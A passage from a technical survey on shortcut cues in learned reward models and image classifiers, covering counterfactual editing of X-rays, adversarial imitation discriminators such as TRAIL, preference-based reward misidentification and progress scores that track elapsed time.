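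*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes FastDiME, a method that edits images using a separate classifier trained to recognise the cue. To remove a pacemaker, the method calculates at each step which pixel changes would make that classifier less confident that a pacemaker is present, and adjusts the image accordingly. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. Adjusting the image in the opposite direction adds a pacemaker. The method does not use the diagnostic network under test to make the edit.

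The cue classifier needs a clear picture, but halfway through the process the picture is still noisy. An earlier method, DiME, ran a whole further round of noise removal at every step to get one. FastDiME instead rearranges the equation above and estimates the clean image directly from the predicted noise $\bar{\epsilon}$:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\bar{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

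This cut the time for editing 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes. In the second half of the process, FastDiME also compares the estimate with the original image and restores the original wherever the two barely differ, which confines the edit to a small area.

To check that the test detects shortcuts, Weng and colleagues trained diagnostic networks on data with a planted cue, which appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images. The 50% version was fully balanced. They then removed the cue from test images that had it and added it to those that did not. The table gives the average change in the network's confidence in the diagnosis.

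| Diagnosis and cue | Positive training images with the cue | Cue removed | Cue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| | 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 75% | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| | 50% | +0.04 | +0.03 |

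The effect grew with the strength of the planted correlation, as expected. The chest drain results show why the test should include both adding and removing the cue. Removing drains lowered confidence by only 0.04 even in the most biased network, while adding them raised it by 0.22. An investigator who had only removed drains might have concluded that the network did not rely on them.

The balanced networks are a useful baseline because nothing in their training encouraged them to rely on the ruler. Removing the ruler and adding it both raised their scores slightly, so changes of a few hundredths here probably reflect the editing itself. Individual images changed more than the averages suggest. In the balanced pacemaker network, confidence rose or fell by 0.12 on a typical image, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so one striking pair of pictures is weak evidence of a cue.

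*RoentMod* describes an editor that takes a chest X-ray and a short prompt naming a disease, and returns the same chest with that disease added. The researchers built it by putting the trained weights of RoentGen, which generates X-rays from text, into a standard image-editing program, with no further training. Two radiologists read 800 of the edited images and judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight diseases appeared in 89–99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The other two appeared in only 76% and 70%, and the researchers dropped those two diseases.

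They used the editor to look for an unusual cue, the presence of other diseases. Sick patients often have several conditions at once, so a network can learn to raise every score when anything looks wrong. The researchers added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and ran four diagnostic models on the results. In each model, adding a single disease changed the scores for all the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other diagnoses by 20 to 58 percentile points.

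The researchers then trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays from the NIH and 136,000 synthetic ones, and compared it with an existing network trained only on real NIH images. On NIH test images, AUROC rose from 0.678 to 0.746 for pneumonia and from 0.766 to 0.901 for pulmonary edema, which is fluid in the lungs. On X-rays from Spain, the gains were mostly smaller. AUROC rose from 0.664 to 0.675 for pneumonia and fell from 0.841 to 0.833 for lung masses.

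The retrained network reacted much less to unrelated diseases, so the edits probably weakened the shortcut. It is less clear how much of the gain in AUROC came from this, because RoentGen had been trained on a large collection of Boston X-rays, and its images may have carried over useful information from them. The retrained network also picked up a mild shortcut of the opposite kind. Each edited image had been made to show one disease, and the network began to underestimate a second disease when it detected a first. Retraining a reward model on edited failures could create a similar problem if every edited image follows one pattern.

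### Looking for cues that nobody has named

All of these tests start with a suspicion about a region, an object or a disease, so they miss any cue that nobody thought to check.

Heat maps, such as the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study, are the usual way to look for possible cues, and they can reveal an unexpected object such as a pacemaker. They are a reasonable source of ideas for the edit test but a poor substitute for it. As with sharpness in the X-rays, a map shows which part of the image the model uses, but not which feature of that part. In the glaucoma study, the map highlighted the optic disc, as it should whether the network compares the structures inside the disc or measures the disc's size. A map also can't easily show that a score depends on the absence of an object. *RoentMod* also cites earlier work in which some heat maps stayed nearly the same after researchers had randomised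 the network's weights.

Alternatively, a computer can search for edits that change the verdict, and a person can inspect what changed. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses such edits to correct the classifier. For each training image, a diffusion-based editor searches for a realistic change that flips the classifier's answer. A "teacher" then compares the two pictures and decides whether the relevant feature has changed. For example, if a smile classifier changes its answer because a copyright tag has faded while the face is the same, the teacher keeps the original label, and the edited picture is added to the training set as a counterexample. The classifier is then retrained, and the cycle repeats.

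Bender and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so a classifier relying purely on the cue would score about 50%. With 1,000 training images and a strong planted correlation, the smile classifier's accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. On tissue slides where the hospital was correlated with cancer, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7%. A competing method scored higher on the slides, at 81.3%, but it used information about which images contained the cue.

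The method also worked when the cue accompanied the label in every training image, as in the COVID-19 data, because the editor creates the missing images in which one appears without the other.

Two things limit the result. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data from which the researchers had removed the correlation, and a team with such data would have less need of the method. The method also worked with human teachers in one test with simple squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance performance. The method also depends on a good editor, since the tissue classifier did not improve at all when the researchers substituted FastDiME or either of two other editors.

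*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a better editor. After it finds one edit that flips the model's answer, it locks the features it changed, so the next edit has to change something else. If removing a bow tie flipped the answer the first time, the second edit must leave the bow tie alone and might remove a hat. This can reveal several cues, but only those that the editor can draw and a person can recognise.

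### When the edit itself misleads

Besides the intended change, editing software can leave blurred patches, faint outlines and a slightly different texture, any of which might affect the score. Mohammad and Younis measured this on two models by inpainting patches of empty background about as large as the objects they had erased. These placebo edits moved the log odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41, while erasing the object moved them by 2.8 to 3.8. Editing therefore accounted for roughly a tenth of the measured effect of erasing an object.

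Traces of the erased object were a bigger problem. An object detector still found the object in 20 of the 100 edited pictures, perhaps from a remaining shadow. Leaving those pictures out lowered the average measured reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228 but hardly changed the ranking of the models. The test was therefore better at comparing models than at measuring the size of an effect.

Editing twice can remove part of the bias that arises when an edit changes more than the cue. Reber and colleagues tested whether starting with a vowel affected a film review's reward, which it should not. They planted typos in the reviews that started with a vowel, then had a language model rewrite those reviews so that they no longer did. The model also corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which wrongly suggested that the vowel had lowered it by two points.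 When the model rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewritten versions gave the correct effect, zero.

With images, one would use the editor to switch the lamp on, use it again to switch the lamp off, and compare the two edited pictures. The correction works if the editor's side effects are the same in both directions and their effect on the score is additive. It fails if, for example, the editor blurs the drawer only when it adds light. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) takes a related precaution by also passing the unedited pictures through the image generator, so that both pictures in each comparison share the generator's artifacts.

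A harder problem arises when the editor has learned the same correlation as the model under test. When the X-ray editor in *RoentMod* was prompted to add edema, it also enlarged the heart in 92% of cases. That is medically reasonable, but it makes a higher score for an enlarged heart correct. The editor also enlarged the heart in 35–50% of the images meant to show something else. The researchers compared the models' scores with radiologists' readings of the edited images, which catches visible side effects but misses those too subtle for a human reader. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by training the cue classifier only on images of sick patients, so that it could not confuse the pacemaker with the disease. An editor trained on robot videos could easily have the same fault and, for example, close the drawer slightly whenever it switches on the lamp.

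An edited picture may also be so unlike real ones that the model's response to it tells us little about ordinary use. This is a serious worry for edits that search for the smallest change that flips an answer, because they may find an adversarial example, a pattern of tiny changes that exploits a local quirk of the network. For edits of a named object, there is some direct evidence against this worry. Mohammad and Younis measured how much 18 models relied on context in edited pictures, and this reliance predicted how often the models reported absent objects in unedited photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The models were VLMs answering questions about still images, so the comparison is worth repeating with robot reward models.

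### Editing a video

When a reward model scores a whole video, an edit has to stay consistent from one frame to the next. An editor that handles each frame separately may draw the lamp slightly differently every time. The resulting flicker adds motion to the video, and a score that depends on motion could change because of the flicker rather than the lamp.

The edit must also leave the physical outcome unchanged. Brightening a lamp meets this condition if the shadows match the new light, but adding a cup in the arm's path does not, because the arm would have hit it. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) instead edits robot images to change the outcome, turning good frames into failures. It replaces or removes the object in the gripper, keeps the robot's pose fixed, and rebuilds the fingers, shadows and reflections. Edits like these could be used for the other half of the test, which measures how the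 real outcome affects the reward model's score.

A learned model of how scenes develop could in principle predict the consequences of an edit. In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (2026) built a model that lets a user remove or change the interaction between two objects, and they compared the resulting changes with those in a simulator. The system's precision in locating objects from video limited the edits, and current methods fall just short of the precision required.

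A simulator avoids these difficulties because it can store the position of every object at every moment. An engineer can replay the stored motion, change only the lamp, and render the images again. The lamp then looks right in every frame, and the outcome is the same because the robot and the drawer move exactly as before. The engineer has to replay the motion rather than rerun the policy, because the policy may act differently in a brighter room.

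Changing the outcome requires a new simulation. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) contains 2,832 altered scenes, each re-simulated after one object was removed, moved, resized or given a different mass. Changing an object's mass leaves the first frame identical but can alter what follows. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) replays successful robot demonstrations with a single fault at a chosen stage, such as letting go too early. An engineer who can change both the cue and the outcome can produce a success and a closely matched failure, each with and without the cue, and fill in all four scores from the drawer example. These images are still simulated, and a cue may affect the score more or less in images from a real camera.

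## Rewards that learn to tell demonstrations apart by appearance

The edits described above test a reward model that has finished training. In adversarial imitation, the reward model keeps training alongside the policy, so a cue that barely affects the reward at first can later dominate it. Engineers use this method when people can demonstrate a task but nobody has written a reward for it. The standard version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), dates from 2016.

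The discriminator $D$ and the policy train in turn. For each image $s$, $D(s)$ is the estimated probability that the image came from a demonstration and not from the agent. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the discriminator's objective as

$$\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_A}[\log(1-D(s))],$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert who gave the demonstrations and $\pi_A$ is the agent. The policy then trains to maximise the reward

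$$R(s) = -\log(1-D(s)).$$

The reward is 0.01 for an image that the discriminator gives a 1% chance of being a demonstration, 0.69 for one at 50%, and 4.6 for one at 99%. The policy is therefore rewarded for producing images that resemble the demonstrations in whatever features the discriminator uses.

### Why the reward gets worse as the agent improves

Suppose the task is to lift a block. At first the agent fails to lift it, so the discriminator can recognise demonstrations by the block in the air. As the agent learns to lift, that difference shrinks. If the agent's images and the demonstrations were otherwise alike, the discriminator would eventually output one half for every image. But if the gripper was a lighter colour in the demonstrations, colour still separates the two sets perfectly. Żołna and colleagues argue that the discriminator therefore relies more and more on such incidental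 features as the agent improves.

A discriminator that uses appearance can shrink the difference in reward between success and failure. The best possible discriminator outputs $p_E/(p_E+p_A)$, where $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the probabilities of the image among demonstrations and among the agent's attempts. The reward is then $\log(1+p_E/p_A)$. If the block is in the air in 50% of demonstration images and 5% of the agent's, the ratio is 10, and the reward is 2.40 for a lifted block and 0.42 for a block on the table. If the discriminator also uses the gripper's colour, and this divides the ratio by 1,000 for every image of the agent, the two rewards fall to 0.010 and 0.0005. The reward for lifting is still higher, but the difference is about 200 times smaller, and ordinary errors in the network's output can be larger than that.

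The agent cannot repaint its gripper, so it cannot exploit this cue, but the reward no longer distinguishes better behaviour from worse. If the agent can change a cue, it may learn to reproduce the cue instead of doing the task. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) illustrates this with a camera operator whose reward comes from a classifier of cows and camels. If the classifier relies on the background, the operator may film scenery with no animal in it.

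The reward formula also causes problems when $D$ is close to 1. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, explains that the reward rises steeply there, so an overconfident discriminator can give huge rewards to poor behaviour. Capping the reward at a fixed maximum limits these spikes, but it cannot restore the differences in reward that disappear when $D$ is close to 0 for everything the agent does.

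### Two irrelevant blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested their argument in simulation, with two kinds of robot arm. People controlled the arms remotely to record 100 demonstrations of each task. The simulator gave one point for every step at which the task was complete, up to 200 per attempt, but the imitation methods had no access to these points.

Plain GAIL failed even on tasks with no planted cue, so the most informative comparison is with a stronger version that uses early stopping. This version ends an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above the attempt's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successes rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can still use success to recognise demonstrations.

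In one experiment, the gripper in the demonstrations was a different colour from the agent's. The stronger version of GAIL did worse at lifting a block than when the colours matched, while the researchers' own method, TRAIL, outperformed the demonstrators.

The next experiment used matching colours but added a blue and a green block to the task of lifting a red one. The extra blocks were irrelevant to the task, and their positions did not differ systematically between the demonstrations and the agent's attempts. But 100 demonstrations contain only 100 starting arrangements, and the discriminator memorised them, so it could identify the agent's attempts by any other arrangement. The table shows the approximate best reward in the first 12 hours of training, with and without data augmentation (randomly distorting the training images).

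| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift red block | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift red block, two extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With augmentation, the extra blocks cut the stronger GAIL's reward from about 165 to about 30, while TRAIL reached about 180. Policies that directly copied the demonstrators' actions did about as well with the extra blocks as without them, so the blocks had not made lifting itself much harder.

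As a control, the researchers started the agent's training attempts from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the agent's attempts from the demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping then did much better, even though they still evaluated it from ordinary starting positions. This is good evidence that the memorised positions caused much of the failure.

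"Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning" also tested the GAIL and TRAIL discriminators on 25 newly recorded demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator scored the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1 but scored the new ones below 0.5, which classifies them as the agent's behaviour. TRAIL's scored both sets about the same. This is an easy test for memorised cues, but it would miss a discriminator's reliance on the gripper's colour, because new demonstrations from the same laboratory would show the same gripper.

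As another control, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every demonstration image and 0 to every image of the agent. This reward contains no information about how well the agent is doing. The agent still earned about half as much reward as TRAIL on the plain lifting task, probably because the demonstrations were also in the memory it trained from. With the extra blocks, it earned less than 5. Moderate success at a simple task therefore does not show that a discriminator's reward was informative.

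### Unlearning cues from the opening frames

TRAIL uses two constraining sets, one of demonstration images and one of the agent's images, chosen to differ only in features irrelevant to the task. Żołna and colleagues used the first ten frames of each attempt. Neither the person nor the agent has done much by then, so a discriminator that can tell these frames apart must be using features unrelated to the task.

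Let $G(s_E, s_A)$ be the ordinary GAIL objective on a batch of expert and agent images, and let $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$ be images from the constraining sets. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\!\left[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\right] G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A).$$

The bracket equals 1 when the discriminator classifies at least half of the opening frames correctly. The second term then penalises it for separating them, which pushes it to stop using the cue. When accuracy falls below one half, the term disappears, so training does not teach the discriminator the reversed labels. Nobody has to list the cues in advance. The gripper's colour is the same throughout an attempt, so a discriminator that has stopped using it in the opening frames has probably stopped using it later too.

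Performance varied little between 1 and 20 frames and gradually declined beyond that. On a harder task that combined the changed gripper with the extra blocks, images from a random policy, run once in the demonstrators' setting and once in the agent's, worked about as well as opening frames.

Augmentation alone could not solve the problem. The researchers randomly changed brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and rotated the images, and added noise, but these changes leave the positions of the blocks visible. Hiding them would also remove the position of the red block, which the discriminator relies on. Generic regularisation, which restricts how complex or sensitive a network can be, has the same weakness because it does not distinguish the red block from the blue one. One such method, spectral normalisation, helped GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed with the extra blocks. Żołna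 and colleagues add that strong regularisation can make matters worse if the irrelevant feature is easier to learn, which fits the later finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks favour features that are easy to extract.

But TRAIL also needed augmentation. Without it, TRAIL's reward with the extra blocks fell from about 180 to about 10. A likely reason is that the constraint covers only the opening frames, so the discriminator can still memorise details of later ones. On this task, a small discriminator on top of a fixed, randomly initialised image network, with early stopping, also did better than copying the demonstrators' actions, though clearly worse than TRAIL.

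Suitable constraining sets are not always available. If the demonstrators switch on a lamp halfway through each attempt, the opening frames do not contain the cue. If they start with the drawer half closed and the agent starts with it open, the opening frames differ in a way that matters, and the constraint would teach the discriminator to ignore the drawer. Running a random policy in the demonstrators' setting requires access to that setting, so this approach can't be used with old recordings or videos from the internet. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that differences that change over time could make the sets difficult or impossible to build, but argue that sets covering only some of the irrelevant features still help.

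### Later work on discriminators

Later experiments with images confirm that a change in appearance can ruin adversarial imitation. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, trained simulated robots from expert videos with different lighting. Three existing methods achieved average returns of 18 to 65, while the new method, C-LAIfO, achieved 895. C-LAIfO trains an image encoder to give similar outputs for differently augmented copies of the same frames, and the discriminator receives only the encoder's output. With a larger visual difference, C-LAIfO's return was 509, but its standard deviation across runs was 235.

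The augmentation had to match the difference between the two settings. When only the lighting differed, random changes in brightness worked, but using no augmentation did poorly, and so did a wider mix that also changed colours and flipped or cropped the images. An engineer using this method must therefore know roughly which cue to remove, whereas TRAIL's opening frames can cover unknown cues. Giammarino and colleagues also found that augmenting images during the discriminator's own training made learning unstable, while Żołna and colleagues had found it essential. The two discriminators receive different inputs, so neither result is enough to decide whether to augment at that stage in a new system.

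Another approach looks for cues that are not equally reliable everywhere. Ovinnikov and Buhmann divide the data into settings, for example by demonstrator, and add a penalty to the discriminator's classification loss $L_e$ in each setting $e$:

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(D) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, L_e(w \cdot D) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $w$ multiplies the discriminator's output and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature predicts the label strongly for one demonstrator and weakly for another, a single discriminator will be underconfident in the first setting or overconfident in the second. Changing $w$ would then reduce the loss, so the gradient is not zero and the penalty applies. The penalty does not apply to features that are equally predictive in every setting.

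On four simulated walking and running robots, the penalised versions had the highest average return in 15 of 16 comparisons, though the results often varied widely between runs. The evidence from a simple navigation task is weaker, because no single value of $\lambda$ was consistently best and the ordinary discriminator beat all four penalised ones in one comparison.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows how pooling data from different demonstrators can create such a cue. In a grid world, three groups of experts reached the same goal by different routes, and one group supplied most of the data. The ordinary learned reward overfitted to these unequal data, while the penalised reward took account of the different routes. In tests on simulated robots with altered body mass, policies trained on the penalised reward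 did better for three of five robots and no worse for the other two.

None of these experiments used images. The penalty would miss the gripper's colour if every demonstrator used the same light gripper, because the colour would then be equally predictive in every setting.

A discriminator can find an irrelevant difference even without images. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) applied GAIL to a robotic tabletop game described by 12 numbers, such as the positions of the ball and the players' pegs. The agent played poorly. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the agent commanded its maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, and Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by speed alone. This is uncertain because the discriminator was only 55–60% accurate, and speed should have allowed much higher accuracy. However,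 the researchers paused its training whenever it became too good at recognising the agent, which may have kept its accuracy low.

### When people compare attempts

Reward models learned from preferences do not compete with the agent, because they never have to work out who made an attempt, but they can still pick up irrelevant features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in simulation. Their reward models received numerical state features, such as positions, joint velocities and forces, rather than images. The study is therefore evidence about how preference learning goes wrong, but only indirect evidence about visual cues.

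In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. The researchers generated 52,326 comparisons from the ground-truth reward and trained a reward model on them. The model chose the better attempt in 96.6% of new pairs. Policies trained on the learned reward made the arm fold up and spin, and they succeeded in 10.0% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for policies trained on the ground-truth reward.

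The learned reward gave the spinning policy an average total of 45.0 and the successful policy only 3.4, so the fault was in the reward, not the policy's training. High joint velocity was weakly correlated with high reward in the comparison data, and the model had given velocity a small positive weight. This did little harm at the usual velocities, but a spinning arm moves so much faster that even a small weight adds up to a large reward. More data raised the success rate only slightly, from 4.0% with 780 comparisons to 5.3% with 7,140 and 10.0% with 52,326.

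Joint angles and velocities play no part in the true reward for the Reacher task. When Tien and colleagues removed such distractor features from the reward model's input, the policies improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing distractors did not help in a task where a robot feeds a patient. There the model misused the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task. It rewarded a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one at the mouth.

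When a simulated labeller got under 3% of the preference labels wrong, policies did much worse, although the reward model's accuracy on test pairs stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than another with 98.5%.

Hiding relevant information had the largest effect. Policies trained with the feeding reward model succeeded 97.3% of the time when the model could observe everything relevant, but 4.0% of the time when it could not observe the food. In the second case, they brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed that information, to judge the task. Without it, the reward model also put more weight on irrelevant features, including a joint angle. Missing evidence can therefore make a model rely more on misleading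 cues, which is a reason to check what the camera captures before looking for shortcuts.

For a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, however, rewards learned from the two larger datasets roughly matched the true reward on which policy was better.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds to isolate the problem, again with numerical inputs. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. Agents that reach the goal stop there, so calm water accompanies success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The researchers limited attempts with low returns to 10% of those recorded, to imitate real datasets in which failures are scarce.

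With the same method, the reward model learned the goal in some runs and the visual cue in others, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the data rule out a shortcut. In one set of 25 runs, standard preference learning failed six times. The researchers' method, which asks people to rank the attempts whose ranking would be most informative, failed twice, though that difference could be chance ($p = 0.082$). In a grid world with lava, standard learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as the new method was with 300.

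Preference learning from images has received less attention. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) includes tests with camera images in which a robot must choose between two cubes by size, with colour as the distractor.

### Inspecting the learned reward

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined rewards learned from images, using heat maps and edited inputs. They trained the models directly on the true reward for each step, which is easier than learning from demonstrations or preferences, and still found shortcuts.

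In the simplest case, an agent moves through a small grid and earns a reward of 1 when it covers a goal block. The heat map suggested that the model used only the image after each move, although the true reward also depends on the image before it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible, and edited the images to check. When they deleted the block while the agent was far from it, the model output a reward close to 1. When they added a second block, the model output about 0 even though the agent had just reached the first.

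Policies trained on this reward nevertheless did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a version of the grid with two goals. In that version, reaching a goal earned about 0 and being anywhere else earned slightly less, so the reward still favoured the right behaviour. It would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goal blocks, because the agent would be rewarded for going to that object.

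The model for the video game Seaquest responded most to the score display. The display changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the model only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the model responded to the ball. A score display resembles the chest drain in the X-ray study. Software agents that work from screenshots encounter many such displays, including progress bars and confirmation messages.

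Hiding the score display made the Seaquest reward model's output much noisier, but a policy trained on that output still scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward with the display hidden. With the display visible, the corresponding scores were 712 and 1,746. Editing the image can reveal that a reward model depends heavily on a cue without predicting how much harm the cue will do when a policy is trained on the reward.

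## Progress scores that follow time and motion instead of the state of the task

The Seaquest reward model relied on a display in the picture. A progress score can instead depend on how long the video has been running, which no single picture shows. The training labels introduce this cue.

Nobody has judged by hand how complete the task is in every frame of a large robot dataset. Researchers usually take a successful recording of $T$ frames and give frame $t$ the label $t/T$, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 and the last frame gets 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a reward model $R$ on an instruction $z$ and the frames so far, $o_{1:t}$, by minimising

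$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2.$$

The first sum contains only the frame's position in the recording, and nothing about the drawer, the cup or the towel. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes as common the underlying assumption that later frames in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. The second sum pairs the instruction with an unrelated video and pushes the score towards 0.

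Using the elapsed fraction of a demonstration, $t/T$, as a progress label assumes that later frames are closer to completion. This is roughly true over a whole demonstration but often false over a few seconds. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a robot that loses its grip on a cloth and puts wrinkles back in while $t/T$ keeps rising. The paper's method corrects such labels, and 13.4% of frames then mark the start of a stretch in which the cloth gets worse. Even so, the corrected labels have a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a model trained on them could still do very well by tracking elapsed time.

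Suppose demonstrations of closing a drawer last between 8 and 12 seconds. A score that rises by 0.1 per second and stops at 1 stays within 0.2 of the label, even though it uses no information about the drawer. If the model receives the whole video at once, it can count the frames and match the label exactly.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) found that, in demonstrations of two repetitive tasks, elapsed time alone gave the correct number of completed repetitions 89% of the time in one task and 80% in the other. The study concerns policies with a memory, not reward models, but the policies had learned from the same kind of data. After an interval in which nothing happened, they overestimated how much of the task they had completed. The demonstrations contained almost no idle time, so training had not penalised reliance on elapsed time.

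Motion is informative for the same reason. Demonstrators rarely move the arm without purpose, so the distance it has travelled rises with the progress label. Both cues are spurious because standing still for five more seconds, or wiping again with an empty gripper, can raise the score without bringing the task closer to completion.

### Why a clock scores perfectly on the usual metric

The standard test of a progress score is value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, introduced. It is the rank correlation between the scores $v_i$ for a successful video and the times $t_i$ of the frames:

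$$\text{VOC} = \rho\big((v_1, \dots, v_N),\, (t_1, \dots, t_N)\big).$$

VOC is 1 if each frame scores higher than the one before it, and −1 if each frame scores lower. A clock's output, $v_i = t_i/T$, rises with every frame, so its VOC is 1. The distance travelled by the arm also has a VOC of 1 as long as the arm keeps moving.

Ma and colleagues originally shuffled the frames before showing them to the model, which made a high VOC harder to achieve because the model could not rely on elapsed time. When researchers apply VOC to models that receive the frames in order, as most reward models do, a model can score well by giving later frames higher values.

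*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant called Cycle-VOC, which plays a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous recording, so that time keeps advancing while the robot undoes its work. The progress score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. A score that only rises with time would get +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, an average of 0. Reversed footage may show impossible events, such as water flowing up into a jug, so a poor Cycle-VOC could partly reflect the model's difficulty with unrealistic video.

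### Reversed and shuffled videos

*ReWiND* creates reversed footage for training by cutting a demonstration video at a random point and appending some of the preceding frames in reverse order. If a ten-frame video is cut at frame 6 and rewound by three frames, the model sees frames 1 to 6 and then 5, 4 and 3. The progress labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that only tracked elapsed time would output 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three frames, so training penalises it. If the cut comes just after the robot has picked up a cup, the result looks somewhat like a robot dropping the cup, without anyone having to record a failure.

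The other countermeasure limits the position code, a signal that marks where each frame belongs in a transformer's input sequence. The network needs some information about order, because a video of pushing looks like a reversed video of pulling. But a code on every frame would also give the network the value of $t$, so Zhang, Luo and colleagues attached a code only to the first frame. This marks the start of the video without numbering the other frames.

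The researchers tested both ideas on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. On successful demonstrations, the usual metric, VOC (the rank correlation between score and time), was 0.79 for the full method and 0.85 when every frame had a position code. The researchers also checked whether each model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the correct order. The full method had a rank correlation of 0.82 on this test. Adding the codes lowered it to 0.71, and removing the reversed videos lowered it further, to 0.56. These averages are coarse, because each task has only three groups to rank and swapping two neighbours cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. But they show that a change can raise VOC and make the model worse at judging failures.

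On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with the ReWiND reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person watching the robot also signalled each success, which added a bonus to the reward and ended the attempt. The experiment therefore does not show that the progress score alone would have been enough.

*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to pairs of frames. The model receives frames $u$ and $v$ from one demonstration and predicts $(v-u)/(T-1)$, which is negative when the pair is in reverse order. Two isolated frames contain no count of elapsed time, so the model has to compare what they show.

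Reversed footage is an imperfect substitute for footage of failure. As Liang and colleagues point out in their survey, a real setback such as a dropped object unfolds forwards in time. A model could learn to recognise backward playback and still miss a cup that slips and falls. Changing the labels avoids this problem. *Grana* (2026) describes an assembly recording in which a robot loses a screw, picks up a drill, and carries it to the empty hole and back. The label stays at 6/9 throughout because none of this motion puts the screw in. However, this approach requires identifying the subtasks first, which $t/T$ does not.

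Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method from Ma and colleagues, uses an existing VLM without further training. It gives the VLM 30 frames from a video and prompts it to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. When the frames were in order, the VLM (Gemini 1.5 Pro) returned steadily rising percentages for successes and failures alike. GVL therefore shuffles the frames so that the VLM can't score progress by their order. The first frame stays in place because, without it, the shuffled frames of a closing drawer could equally well come from an opening one.

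When the frames are shuffled, value-order correlation (VOC) can help detect success, because the vision-language model (VLM) can usually restore the order of a smooth success but not of a failed attempt full of repeated movements. On six simulated tasks, classifying an attempt as successful when its VOC exceeded 0.5 was correct 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, VOC had nearly the same distribution for successes and failures.

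### A benchmark where time and task come apart

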